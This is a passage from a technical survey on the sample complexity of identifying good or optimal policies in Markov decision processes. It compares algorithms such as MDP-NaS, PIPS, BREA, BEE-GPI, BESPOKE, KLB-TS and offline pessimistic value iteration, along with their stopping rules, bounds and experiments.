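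### Tracking the best way to explore

Another approach is to compute the best exploration policy for the estimated problem and follow it, as Track-and-Stop does for bandits. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere, 2021) does this with an algorithm called MDP Navigate-and-Stop (MDP-NaS). It applies to problems without episodes, where the learner follows one long trajectory and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step.

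Because the exact lower bound is hard to compute, MDP-NaS minimises an upper bound on it instead:

max_{s, a≠π⋆(s)} H(s,a)/ω(s,a) + H⋆/(S · min_s ω(s,π⋆(s))).

Here ω(s,a) is the share of time the learner spends taking action a in state s. H(s,a) is of order 1/Δ(s,a)² when the next state's value varies little, and larger otherwise. H⋆ reflects how many samples are needed to confirm the optimal actions, and it depends on the smallest gap. The function above is convex in ω, so a standard convex optimization method can find the best shares.

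At each step, MDP-NaS estimates the problem from its data and computes the best share of samples for each state-action pair. It then follows the average of the exploration policies it has computed so far, but with some probability takes a random action instead. It stops when its data are much more likely under its estimate than under any problem with a different optimal policy.

As δ goes to 0, the expected number of steps divided by log(1/δ) is at most 2U_o, where U_o is the smallest value of the function above. The factor of 2 appears because the stopping rule includes one log(1/δ) term for errors in the rewards and another for errors in the transitions. An algorithm that could solve the exact problem would be within a factor of 2 of the lower bound, but U_o can be much larger than the exact problem's value. Kone and Jamieson report that the resulting constant is worse than MOCA's.

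The random actions can also take up a large share of the learning time. Al Marjani and colleagues show why with a chain of S states, where the best reward is at the far end and two of the three actions send the learner back to the start. Early on, the learner may underestimate the value of the far end and try only to find out which of these two equivalent actions is better. It then reaches the far end only by taking S − 1 random steps toward it in a row. If the probability of a random action at step t falls faster than t^{−1/(S−1)}, the learner may visit the far end only finitely many times and never correct its mistake.

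The guarantee uses a probability of random actions that decays even more slowly. With eight states and no knowledge of how they connect, the learner takes a random action at step t with probability t^{−1/16}, which is still about 42% after a million steps.

*Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that computes the shares for a problem sampled from the learner's posterior distribution rather than for the estimated problem. The variant has no stopping rule.

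### Playing the game instead of solving it

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm PIPS (Policy Identification via Posterior Sampling) attains the exact constant in the lower bound without solving the optimisation problem. The bound describes a game between an explorer and an adversary. PIPS plays one round of this game per episode, taking both sides, and both improve over time.

It starts with a prior distribution over problems, with every mean reward between 0 and 1 equally likely and every set of transition probabilities equally likely. In each episode, it does the following:

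1. Compute the best policy for the problem estimated from the data so far. This is the policy that PIPS would return if it stopped now.
2. Draw problems at random from a widened version of the posterior until it finds one where that policy isn't optimal. This is the challenger.
3. Play the current exploration policy for one episode. With a small probability that shrinks over time, play a forced exploration policy instead.
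4. Give each action an artificial reward equal to the evidence that one sample of it would provide against the challenger.
5. Change the exploration policy slightly towards actions that lead to more of this reward.

The second step plays the adversary's side. Given the data, the widened posterior density of a problem M′ is proportional to

exp(−η_t Σ_{h,s,a} n_h(s,a) · KL_{h,s,a}(M̂, M′)).

M̂ is the estimated problem, n_h(s,a) is the number of samples, and KL_{h,s,a} is the sum of the reward and transition divergences between M̂ and M′ for that action. The sum over actions is the total evidence against M′. Alternatives with little evidence against them are therefore much more likely to be drawn, and the learner doesn't need to search for the one with the least evidence against it. The factor η_t is below 1 and shrinks like t^{−ς}, for a constant ς between 0 and 1. It acts as a learning rate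 and keeps the adversary from reacting too strongly to the latest data.

The fourth and fifth steps update the exploration policy. For an action with estimated mean reward μ̂ and mean θ in the challenger, the artificial reward is (μ̂ − θ)²/2 plus the divergence between the estimated transition probabilities and the challenger's. PIPS raises extremely small probabilities in the challenger to a minimum value so that the reward stays finite. It then optimistically estimates how much artificial reward the exploration policy collects from each action onwards. In each state at each step, a separate online learning rule shifts probability towards the actions with higher estimates. This needs only one backward pass per episode, without having to solve a new planning problem completely.

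In the two-step example, the hardest alternatives make a2 slightly better than a1 in s1 or in s2. In s1, the adversary moves the two mean rewards by 0.1 each until they meet, so each visit gives evidence of 0.1²/2 = 0.005. In s2, it moves them by 0.05 each, so each visit gives 0.00125. If the learner has visited s2 too rarely, most challengers differ from the estimated problem there, so the exploration policy learns to take a2 in s0 more often. This process settles at the 20/80 split from the lower bound. Each episode then gives evidence of 0.001 on average against either alternative, which equals 1/T(M) because the characteristic time T(M) is 1,000.

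The forced exploration policy prevents unlucky early samples from making PIPS overlook a state permanently. PIPS picks a random combination of state, action and step, gives it a reward of 1, and plays the policy that it estimates is most likely to reach it. It does this with probability t^{−γ} in episode t, for a constant γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, that is about 16 of the first 10,000 episodes. PIPS needs far fewer forced episodes than MDP-NaS needs random actions, partly because it plans how to reach the state instead of relying on chance.

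### What PIPS guarantees

Kone and Jamieson prove two results about PIPS. First, the posterior probability that the true optimal policy is suboptimal shrinks at the rate exp(−t/T(M)), the fastest possible for any algorithm. Second, if PIPS stops once a set number of draws contains no challenger, then

E[τ] ≤ T(M) log(1/δ) + o(log(1/δ)),

where the last term becomes negligible relative to log(1/δ) as δ goes to 0. The lower bound has the same constant T(M), without extra powers of H or logarithms.

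The conditions are restrictive:

- The learner must find an exactly optimal policy. Kone and Jamieson describe a version for ε above 0, but say that its guarantee is suboptimal.
- The problem must have a single optimal policy, which rules out the two-step example with the motorway always open.
- The rewards are Gaussian with variance 1.
- The result is only asymptotic. The term o(log(1/δ)) may depend on S, A and H in any way, so the formula's 3,000 episodes for the two-step example at δ = 0.05 aren't a guarantee. Even the proof that PIPS errs with probability at most δ holds only in the limit of small δ.

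Drawing one candidate problem and checking whether the current policy is optimal in it takes on the order of S²AH operations, the same as computing the gaps of a known problem. But PIPS may need to draw many candidates before it finds a challenger.

After t episodes of good exploration, the chance that a draw is a challenger is very roughly exp(−η_t t/T(M)). In the two-step example after 10,000 episodes, PIPS would need about 22,000 draws to find a challenger without the widening factor η_t, about 54 with η_t = t^{−0.1}, and only one or two with η_t = t^{−0.5}. But as PIPS widens the posterior more, its challengers resemble the hardest alternative less. With η_t = t^{−0.5}, the posterior after 10,000 episodes is as wide as if the learner had seen only 100, so exploration would take much longer to reach the best split.

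In 2023, Al-Marjani and colleagues asked whether any polynomial-time algorithm can nearly match their lower bound. They suggested that if none can, MDPs would be fundamentally different from bandits, where efficient algorithms match the corresponding bound. PIPS gives a largely positive answer for exact identification with a unique optimal policy as δ goes to 0. It even matches the stronger lower bound that includes the cost of learning transitions. It still has to be shown that the number of draws stays manageable as the problem grows. The question is also open for positive tolerances, which Al-Marjani and colleagues included, and for moderate δ, such as 0.05. For moderate δ, Kone and Jamieson say that the existing bounds contain large second-order terms and are often impossible to rank.

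### How PIPS did in experiments

Kone and Jamieson compared PIPS on three problems with the optimistic algorithm BPI-UCBVI, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and SSR. PSRL draws a problem from its posterior and plays the best policy for it. SSR is a variant of PSRL that randomises the estimated values instead of the whole problem. None of the algorithms used a stopping rule. Kone and Jamieson measured how often the recommended policy was optimal after a given number of episodes, and how close its value was to the optimal one. The number of runs per setting is 50 in the text but 64 in the plot captions.

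The first problem was adapted from a family of problems by Wagenmaker and colleagues, in which a learner can reliably reach some important states only by taking a bad first action. The second was RiverSwim, a chain of eight states with ten steps per episode, where the learner has to keep moving right to reach a large reward and gets little reward along the way.

The third was a combination lock with ten states, ten steps and three actions. One action in each state moves the learner forward with probability 0.99, the others send it back to the start, and only the last state gives a reward. A learner acting at random would reach the last state about once in 21,500 episodes.

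Kone and Jamieson report that PIPS outperformed the other algorithms, with the largest advantage on the first problem. The theory predicts this, because the other three choose policies that look good, so they rarely visit the states that a bad first action reaches. On the same problem, the posterior of PIPS also converged much faster than that of PSRL.

The experiments show that PIPS explores better than algorithms that mostly seek reward, but they don't include MOCA, PEDEL, PRINCIPLE or PERP. The theorem also requires a unique optimal policy, which the combination lock doesn't have. A learner sent back to the start in the middle of an episode has too few steps left to reach the reward, so all its actions are equally good. PIPS can evidently work without a unique optimal policy, at least when it doesn't have to decide when to stop.

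### The methods side by side

The table includes MOCA for comparison. "Visits" refers to how the probability of reaching states enters the leading term of each bound.

| Method | Gap | Visits | Computation | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCA | Value gap | Best exploration policy for each step separately | Polynomial | Any ε and δ, with large lower-order terms |
| EPRL | Deterministic return gap | Minimum flow | Polynomial; one planning problem per remaining action | Deterministic transitions; within H² and logarithms of the lower bound for small δ |
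| PEDEL | Policy gap | Squared visitation probabilities of each policy | Lists up to A^{SH} policies | Small ε, any δ; near the lower bound if good policies differ enough |
| PRINCIPLE | Policy gap | Highest visitation probability for each action, weighted by policy gaps | Polynomial; linear programs | Any ε and δ, with large lower-order terms |
| PERP | Policy gap | Squared differences from the best policy, plus the cost of learning a reference | Lists all candidate policies | Any ε and δ, with a large lower-order term |
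| MDP-NaS | Value gap, with the smallest gap for optimal actions | Share of time spent on each action | Polynomial; a convex problem at each step | Discounted rewards, exact identification, unique optimal policy, δ → 0 |
| PIPS | None explicitly; evidence against the closest alternative | Visitation probabilities of the best exploration policy | S²AH operations per candidate problem | Exact identification, unique optimal policy, δ → 0; attains the exact constant |

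## Deciding when to stop

A PAC learner doesn't know the gaps, so it has to judge from its data whether it can already vouch for its current policy.

### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule compares an upper and a lower limit on the optimal value. BPI-UCRL, the optimistic algorithm with upper estimates Q̄ and lower estimates Q̲, stops after the first episode in which

max_a Q̄_1(s_1,a) − max_a Q̲_1(s_1,a) ≤ ε.

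Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that this difference is at most three times the expected sum of the bonuses along the learner's next episode. The bonuses shrink as data accumulate, so the rule eventually stops the learner on every problem, but this can take a very long time. In the two-step example, nearly all episodes go through s1, and the difference after t episodes is about 6√(β/t), where β is the logarithmic factor in the bonuses. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, β is about 165, so the learner would need roughly 60 million episodes before stopping.

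A likelihood-ratio rule measures the evidence against every problem in which the current policy would be wrong. Let M̂ be the problem estimated from the data, N(s,a) the number of samples of each action, and Alt(M̂) the set of problems with a different optimal policy. The learner stops once

min_{M′ ∈ Alt(M̂)} Σ_{s,a} N(s,a) [KL(R̂(s,a), R′(s,a)) + KL(P̂(·|s,a), P′(·|s,a))] ≥ β(t,δ).

If the learner explores in the best proportions, the left side grows by about 1/T(M) per episode, where T(M) is the characteristic time from the lower bound. A threshold of log(1/δ) would then match the lower bound. The threshold has to be higher, though, because the learner checks it repeatedly and has to estimate many quantities at once. In MDP-NaS, the algorithm for discounted problems, Al Marjani and colleagues use separate thresholds for rewards and transitions and add them. The one for transitions is

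log(2/δ) + (S − 1) Σ_{s,a} log(e[1 + N(s,a)/(S − 1)]).

In the two-step example, where T(M) is 1,000, this part alone would prevent the learner from stopping before about 130,000 episodes at δ = 0.05. Almost all of those episodes come from the sum, which doesn't depend on δ.

The minimum is also hard to compute. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani and Proutiere, 2020) shows that the search splits into one search for each suboptimal action, because in any alternative problem, switching to one of these actions in a single state must improve the old policy. But even these smaller searches aren't convex. In the paper's example, a1 is best in two problems, with a value of 2.51 against 2.50 for a2 in the first and 1.02 against 1.00 in the second. Averaging the two problems' rewards and transition probabilities gives a third problem where a2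 is best, with a value of 1.75 against 1.67 for a1. MDP-NaS avoids the search by using a simpler quantity that is never larger than the minimum, which makes it stop later.

PIPS replaces the search with the random draws it already makes to find a challenger. Kone and Jamieson turn these into a stopping rule by limiting their number to

B(t,δ), of order exp(η_t β(t,δ)) · log(t/δ),

where η_t is the widening factor and β(t,δ) is log(1/δ) plus a term of order log t. If all B(t,δ) draws agree that the current policy is optimal, PIPS stops and returns it.

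The limit on the number of draws, B(t,δ), follows from the likelihood threshold β(t,δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the evidence against the true problem never exceeds this threshold. If the current policy is wrong, the true problem is a challenger, so each draw produces a challenger with probability very roughly exp(−η_t β(t,δ)). The learner almost certainly finds one within B(t,δ) draws.

The table shows what this means for the two-step example at δ = 0.05, assuming that β(t,δ) = log(t/δ), the constant in B is 1, and the learner explores in the best proportions.

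| Widening factor η_t | Draws allowed after 10,000 episodes | Episodes before PIPS stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no widening) | 2.4 million | 15,000 |
| t^{−0.1} | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| t^{−0.5} | 14 | nearly 9 million |

With strong widening, each check takes little compute, but challengers keep appearing because the posterior stays so wide. The theory doesn't cover the first row because it requires η_t to shrink. As δ goes to 0, the differences between the rows become negligible relative to log(1/δ).

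### Having a good policy without being able to prove it

A learner may recommend a good policy long before it can stop. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes verifiable sample complexity, which is the usual PAC notion, from unverifiable sample complexity. In the unverifiable case, the learner makes a recommendation after every sample, and the sample complexity is the number of samples until, with probability at least 1 − δ, all later recommendations are within ε of the best. The learner does not detect when this happens.

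Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions in a bandit are within ε of the best. Ten actions picked at random include a good one about 65% of the time, so a learner can find a good action by trying a small share of them. Proving that the action is good requires sampling all 1,000, since any untried action could be much better. If the other 900 actions are all about ε worse than the good ones, then up to constants and logarithms, finding a good action takes 10/ε² samples and proving that it is good takes 1,000/ε².

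Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested this on 9,061 captions from a cartoon contest in *The New Yorker*, using readers' votes on whether each caption was funny. LUCB, a standard PAC algorithm, needed several million samples to certify a caption within about 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a wide range of ε, an algorithm designed to find good captions without certifying them needed several orders of magnitude fewer samples than LUCB.

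In reinforcement learning, Tirinzoni and colleagues proved how large the difference can be. In their problem, the learner moves down a binary tree of states to a leaf and stays there until step H − 1, whatever actions it takes. Every action at step H − 1 leads to the same final state. One of the two actions in the final state has a mean reward of ε, and every other mean reward is zero. All rewards are noisy, so the learner doesn't know this.

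For a learner that minimizes regret, this is a bandit with two actions. Only the last choice matters, and the regret of an optimistic algorithm over T episodes is at most

(8/ε) log(2SAHT²) + 2ε.

The numbers of states and actions appear only inside the logarithm. To turn low regret into a policy by picking a past policy at random, the average regret must fall to εδ. This takes at most about

(2/(ε²δ)) · (36 log(2SAH) + 16 log(17/(ε²δ)) + 9ε²)

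episodes. But any (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm needs at least

E[τ] ≥ SA log(1/(4δ)) / (16ε²)

episodes on the same problem. The proof uses the lower bound for deterministic transitions. At step H − 1, the learner can be in at least S/4 states with A actions each. It has to try each of these actions at least log(1/(4δ))/(4ε²) times, in case one of them hides a large reward. Each episode tries only one of them, so the requirements add up.

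As on the flat MDP, any answer would be right, because the best policy earns only ε.

The theorem describes how the two numbers grow with the size of the problem, but at ordinary sizes the formulas don't show which is larger. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a problem of the shop's size, the PAC lower bound is about 1,000 episodes, while the formula for low regret allows about 1.8 million. The lower bound exceeds the low-regret formula only when SA reaches about 300,000. Much of this is due to the factor 1/δ.

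Still, the result shows that a gap-dependent regret bound can't in general be converted into a PAC guarantee by calculating when the average regret becomes small. The theorem also answers a question that Wagenmaker and colleagues had left open, by showing that the term |OPT(ε)|/ε² in MOCA's bound, which grows with the number of near-optimal actions, is unavoidable on some problems.

### Ties, and what the tolerance is for

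When two policies are exactly equally good, a learner that must return an optimal one with probability at least 1 − δ needs an infinite number of episodes in expectation. For example, if two web pages sell equally well and δ = 0.05, the learner returns one of them, say page 1, with probability at least 0.475. If the mean of page 2 were higher by a small amount x, page 1 would be the wrong answer, and the learner could return it with probability at most 0.05. By the change-of-measure inequality for bandits, with rewards of variance 1, the learner must therefore sample page 2 at least about 1.5/x² times on average when the pages are tied. This holds for every positive x, so the expected number of samples is infinite.

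The same thing happens in the two-step example if both actions in s2 give a reward of 0.5. The evidence against the closest alternative then never builds up, and PIPS would keep drawing problems where the other action in s2 is slightly better.

If the tolerance ε is positive, x is at least ε, so the number of samples stays finite. In the two-step example, the constant in the lower bound is about 227 with the tie in s2 and ε = 0.01, compared with 219 without the tie.

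Al Marjani and Proutiere object that earlier stopping rules can find the best policy only if the learner knows the smallest gap and sets ε below it, so that only the best policy qualifies. According to Al Marjani and colleagues, estimating every Q⋆ value to within less than half the smallest gap is enough to identify the best policy, and in the worst case this accuracy is also necessary. In practice, ε is better understood as the loss per episode the user is willing to accept.

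A positive tolerance adds a difficulty because several answers can be correct. Al Marjani and colleagues assume a unique optimal policy partly for this reason, since tests with overlapping answers are already hard for bandits. The best way to explore depends on which answer the learner is trying to prove. If that answer keeps changing, the learner's samples end up in proportions that aren't optimal for any of them. Degenne and Koolen (2019), in *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers*, solve this for bandits with an algorithm called Sticky Track-and-Stop. It lists the answers that could still be the easiest to prove, picks the one that comes first in a fixed order, and samples to prove that one. It is optimal as δ goes to 0. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, proved guarantees for both Track-and-Stop and Sticky Track-and-Stop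 that don't rely on this limit.

### Spending a fixed budget

A user who can run only a limited number of episodes may prefer to drop the certificate. In the fixed-budget setting, the learner plays exactly B episodes and returns a policy. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) points out that, for bandits, running such an algorithm with repeatedly doubled budgets captures the unverifiable sample complexity. Kim, Kim and Jun (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Fixed-Budget Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first gap-dependent fixed-budget guarantee for MDPs with several steps.

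Their algorithm, BREA, takes only B as input. Like MOCA, it works backwards from the last step, explores with artificial rewards, and follows each sampled action with the policy already learned for the later steps. At each step, it does the following:

1. Spend half of the step's budget on learning how to reach each state, and save the policies that worked.
2. Group the states that are about equally easy to reach.
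3. In each group, rerun the saved policies to sample all remaining state-action pairs equally often.
4. Drop the action that trails the best one in its state by the largest margin, or fix the choice in a state that has only one action left. Then repeat step 3 with more samples per pair until every state has one action.

The last two steps adapt a bandit method called Successive Accepts and Rejects. It needs no confidence intervals, because it only ranks the estimated gaps and drops the largest. In the two-step example, s1 and s2 fall into the same group. If the estimates are accurate, the algorithm drops a2 in s1 first and then fixes a1 there. Each action in s2 ends up with about 32% of the group's samples, a1 in s1 with about 21%, and a2 in s1 with about 16%. The harder comparison, in s2, gets the most data without any prior information about which one is harder.

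Write Δ̃ for the effective gap, as in MOCA's measure. Kim and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a policy that loses more than ε is at most

exp(−Ω̃(εB/C_1)) + exp(−Ω̃(B/C_2(ε))), where

C_2(ε) = H⁵ max_h C_h² Σ_s (1/W_h(s)) Σ_a 1/max{Δ̃_h(s,a), ε/W_h(s)}².

The symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithms, and C_1 is a polynomial in S, A and H, up to logarithms. C_h measures how little control the learner has over the state it reaches at step h. It is 1 if the learner can reach every possible state with certainty, and S if all states are reachable and the learner's actions make no difference.

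One run satisfies this bound for every ε above a threshold, so the bound describes the whole distribution of the loss. A PAC guarantee covers only the ε that the user chose in advance. Ties also cause no problem, because the learner never has to decide whether to stop.

In the two-step example, C_2 without the factor H⁵ is about 256 for any ε up to 0.1, close to MOCA's 263. C_2 can be much larger than MOCA's measure when one policy covers many states, because it sums the contributions of the states. For the clinic with ten equally common types of patient, two treatments and a gap of 0.1, C_h is 10 and C_2 is 2 million, while MOCA's measure is 2,000. If the target accuracy is also given as an input, a variant of BREA replaces C_h² with a term for near-optimal actions similar to MOCA's.

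The threshold on ε is

2SH² · (1 + B′ log 2/c(B′))^{−0.63}, with B′ = B/(2SH),

where c(B′) is another polynomial in S, A and H, up to logarithms. For the two-step example, the threshold falls to 0.01 only after about 3.9 million episodes, even if c(B′) were as small as 1.

Kim and colleagues also haven't shown that dropping the certificate saves episodes. In the tree problem of Tirinzoni and colleagues, every policy is within ε of the best, yet C_2(ε) is still at least of order SA/ε², as is the number of episodes needed by a learner that must certify its policy. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better bound could shrink as the number of good policies grows, as bandit bounds do. Because C_2 depends on unknown gaps, a user can't calculate the probability that a particular run failed.

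### Settling for a policy that is good enough

Often, the user already has a standard to beat, such as the success rate of an existing treatment. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, call this problem good-policy identification. Given a threshold μ_0, the learner must do the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

- If V⋆ > μ_0, return a policy with an expected total reward of at least μ_0.
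- If V⋆ < μ_0, report that no such policy exists.

If V⋆ equals μ_0, Degenne and Koolen's results imply that the expected number of episodes is infinite, for much the same reason as with ties. Li and Cheung therefore exclude this case. They also assume that the learner knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions and the distribution of starting states.

Their algorithm, BEE-GPI, works in phases. In each phase, it explores optimistically with a loose error probability of 3^{−k} in phase k, until a candidate policy appears to beat μ_0, the upper limit on V⋆ falls below μ_0, or the phase's budget runs out. If it has a candidate, it plays that policy N times and returns it once the average total reward V̂ satisfies

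V̂ − √(H² log(2·5^k (log₂ 2N)²/δ)/N) ≥ μ_0.

If this doesn't happen within a set number of plays, the next phase begins. The algorithm waits until a phase's error probability is below δ/10 before reporting that no good policy exists.

Let D = |V⋆ − μ_0|. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, Li and Cheung prove these bounds on the expected number of episodes:

| Case | Upper bound for BEE-GPI | Lower bound for any algorithm, on hard examples |
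|---|---|---|
| A good policy exists | H² log(1/δ)/D² + H⁴S²A log(HSA)/D² | H log(1/δ)/D² + H²SA/D² |
| No good policy exists | H⁴[SA log(1/δ) + S²A log log(1/δ)]/D² | HSA log(1/δ)/D² |

When a good policy exists, the factor multiplying log(1/δ) doesn't contain S or A. The learner can search at low confidence and use the strict δ only to check a single policy, which amounts to estimating one average. To show that no good policy exists, the learner has to rule out every policy at the strict δ.

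For moderate δ, the search term dominates. At the shop's size with D = 1 and δ = 0.05, the log(1/δ) term is about 300 episodes and the search term is over 100 million, ignoring constant factors. The lower bound shows that on some problems every algorithm needs a search term that grows with SA, but BEE-GPI's search term is larger by a factor of about H²S.

Checking a candidate policy against a threshold μ_0 can be harder than finding the best policy when μ_0 is close to V⋆. In the two-step example, where V⋆ is 0.896, the check takes about 76 episodes for μ_0 = 0.5 and about 330,000 for μ_0 = 0.89, ignoring constants. The lower bound for identifying the optimal policy exactly is about 2,120. When the learner compares two policies, the rewards they collect with the same frequency cancel, which doesn't happen when it compares one policy with a fixed number.

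*An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) studies the version with one state and one step. It also bounds the unverifiable sample complexity.

Li and Cheung compared BEE-GPI with BPI-UCRL on two small chains with four states, two actions and eight steps, at δ = 0.001. They gave BPI-UCRL the exact value of V⋆ − μ_0 as its tolerance, which a real learner wouldn't know. BEE-GPI still needed fewer episodes, averaged over 20 runs, at all five thresholds. A good policy existed in every test, so the experiments don't cover the harder case where none exists.

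## Learning from a simulator, a fixed dataset or features

The learners described so far start every episode at the beginning and keep separate estimates for each state and action. A learner with a simulator can sample any state directly. A learner with only a fixed dataset can't explore. When there are too many states to estimate separately, the learner has to generalise from features of the states and actions. How much a gap reduces the number of samples needed differs greatly between these settings.

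### Sampling any state on request

In the two-step example, a learner with a simulator can draw exactly the samples that each action needs, for a total of about 263 calls, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best online learner needs about 250 episodes. The simulator saves little here because a driver can take the side roads at will. If drivers could reach the side roads only when the motorway was closed, an online learner would need 20,000 episodes to find the better action in s2, while a learner with a simulator would still need only 200 calls for that state.

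Al Marjani and Proutiere prove a lower bound for exact identification with a simulator. It has the same form as the characteristic time T(M), except that the learner can divide its samples among state-action pairs in any proportions, including those that no policy can produce.

The first algorithm with a gap-dependent guarantee in this setting was BESPOKE, by Zanette, Kochenderfer and Brunskill (2019), in *Almost Horizon-Free Structure-Aware Best Policy Identification with a Generative Model*. It applies to problems with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, so the total reward is at most 1/(1−γ), which plays the role of the horizon H. As Al-Marjani and colleagues state the bound, BESPOKE needs at most about log(1/δ) times

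Σ_{s,a} min{ 1/((1−γ)³ε²), σ²(s,a)/D(s,a)² + 1/((1−γ)D(s,a)) }

simulator calls, up to logarithms, where

D(s,a) = max{Δ(s,a), (1−γ)ε} and σ²(s,a) = Var[R(s,a)] + γ² Var[V⋆(s′)].

The first term in the minimum is the number of samples that one state-action pair needs in the worst case. The fraction σ²/D² is the number of samples needed in a bandit problem with a gap of D when each sample has variance σ². Here, that variance includes the randomness of the next state's value. The last term accounts for rare outcomes far from the mean. The tolerance appears as (1−γ)ε because a loss of x at every step adds up to x/(1−γ).

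For a wrong action with a large gap, the horizon affects the bound only through the size of the values. Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, and every action has σ² = 0.25. A wrong action with a gap of 0.1 then adds 25 + 100 = 125 to the sum, compared with 10 million in the worst case.

The best action in the same state contributes about 260,000. Its gap is zero, so D falls to (1−γ)ε = 0.001 and σ²/D² is 250,000. Every state has at least one best action, so Wagenmaker and colleagues object that BESPOKE's complexity grows at least as fast as S/ε², however large the gaps are. The exception is when neither the reward nor the next state's value is random, because σ² is then zero and the best action contributes only 1/((1−γ)²ε).

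BESPOKE needs so many samples of the best actions because it keeps sampling until it can bound the loss of its policy by ε, and it computes this bound from the estimation errors of the actions that the policy uses. MOCA does not need so many when every state has a single best action.

The sum also leaves out a start-up phase. BESPOKE begins by sampling every pair

2 · 625² · γ² S log(1/δ)/(1−γ)²

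times. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 19 million calls in total. Al Marjani and Proutiere ran BESPOKE on random problems and found that this phase accounted for more than 99% of its samples, so the part that adapts to the gaps hardly mattered.

The KLB-TS algorithm identifies the optimal policy exactly. It samples each state-action pair once, then estimates how many samples it needs to show that each wrong action is suboptimal. This number grows with 1/Δ² and with the variance of the next state's value. It samples the wrong actions in proportion to these numbers and gives all the best actions equal shares. The shares have an explicit formula, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem to find them.

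The guarantee for KLB-TS doesn't contain ε, but the part of the bound for the best actions is at least of order S/((1−γ)²Δ_min²), so a single state whose top two actions are nearly tied raises the number of samples of the best action in every state. The guarantee also holds only as δ goes to 0. In the experiments, KLB-TS used far fewer samples than BESPOKE, even though BESPOKE had the true value of Δ_min. But at moderate δ, KLB-TS needed more samples than its asymptotic formula predicts, and the two agreed only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴.

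*A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how a learner without a simulator can still use BESPOKE's sampling plan by travelling to the states. BESPOKE computes how many more samples of each state-action pair it needs, and a separate exploration routine collects them. The resulting guarantee can be suboptimal by a factor of D, the longest average travel time between two states, but on many problems it may still be better than an optimistic algorithm's.

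With a simulator, a learner can also plan from one state without learning about the rest. A program that plays a board game, for example, needs only a good next move. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) gives an algorithm, MDP-GapE, whose sample bound depends on the gap of each action at the starting state. The bound doesn't depend on S, but it grows exponentially with H. With K actions and B possible next states after each, there are (BK)^H trajectories, which is 10¹⁰ for K = 5, B = 2 and H = 10. Large gaps at the first step reduce the number of samples needed to compare the first moves but don't remove the exponential growth.

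### Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital that wants to improve its treatment rules may have only the records of past patients. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives N episodes generated by a data policy μ and must return a policy without collecting more. If the records never include the best treatment, the learner can't find it, even if it is much better than the others. Guarantees therefore depend on how well the data cover the actions that an optimal policy takes.

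The standard approach is pessimism, the opposite of optimism. The learner works backwards from the last step, subtracts a bonus from each estimate, and takes the action with the highest lower estimate Q̲. If all the lower estimates are valid, they are the exact values of an imaginary problem with the same transitions but smaller rewards. Let E_h(s,a) be the amount by which the reward is smaller. The learner's policy π̂ is optimal in the imaginary problem, and no policy earns more there than in the real one, so

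V^π̂ ≥ V̲^π̂ ≥ V̲^{π⋆} = V⋆ − Σ_{h,s,a} w_h^⋆(s,a) E_h(s,a),

where V̲ is a value in the imaginary problem. The loss is therefore at most the average shortfall E along the optimal policy's path. Errors on wrong actions don't appear in the sum. In the two-step example, if no driver in the data ever took the side roads from the start, the lower estimate for a2 in s0 would be zero, and the learner would choose the motorway without finding out how bad the side roads are. An online learner has to try a2 to rule it out.

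Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the pessimistic algorithm VI-LCB under two coverage assumptions. The weaker one limits the coverage ratio κ, the largest value of w_h^⋆(s,a)/w_h^μ(s,a). If κ = 2, every action that the optimal policy takes is at least half as common in the data as it would be under that policy. The stronger one requires the data policy to take every action on the optimal policy's path with probability at least w_min, which implies that κ is at most 1/w_min.

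The table gives the number of episodes needed under each assumption, up to constants and logarithms, using the upper bounds without log(1/δ). In the last column, the data policy always takes a1 in s0 and picks each action half the time in s1 and s2, so κ = 2 and w_min = 0.005, the share of episodes in which the policy takes a1 in s2.

| Coverage and gap | Upper bound | Lower bound | Two-step example, ε = 0.01 |
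|---|---|---|---|
| κ, no gap | H³Sκ log(1/δ)/ε² | H³Sκ/ε² | 480,000 |
| κ and Δ_min | H⁴Sκ log(1/δ)/(εΔ_min) | H²Sκ/(εΔ_min) | 96,000 |
| w_min and Δ_min | H³ log(1/δ)/(w_min Δ_min²) | H/(w_min Δ_min²) | 160,000 |

The first row is the worst-case rate from earlier work. The shortfall after n samples is of order 1/√n, and a pair on the optimal path has about N·w^μ samples, so the average shortfall at one step is of order

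Σ_s w^⋆(s)/√(N w^μ(s)) ≤ √(κ/N) Σ_s √(w^⋆(s)) ≤ √(Sκ/N).

Setting this equal to ε gives N = Sκ/ε², apart from powers of H.

With a gap, small shortfalls do no harm, because they can't make a wrong action look better than the right one. Wang, Cui and Du prove that the loss is at most

2 Σ_{h,s,a} w_h^⋆(s,a) max{0, E_h(s,a) − Δ_min/(2H)}.

For any positive x, max{0, E − x} is at most E²/x. Since E² is of order 1/n, the loss falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N, which gives the second row.

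The lower bound in that row shows that 1/ε is the best possible rate under the weaker assumption. Suppose the optimal policy visits some state with probability ε/Δ_min. Choosing the wrong action there lowers the expected return by ε, so the learner has to get it right, which takes about 1/Δ_min² samples. If the state's share of the data is κ times smaller than its share under the optimal policy, collecting them takes

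(1/Δ_min²) · κ/(ε/Δ_min) = κ/(εΔ_min)

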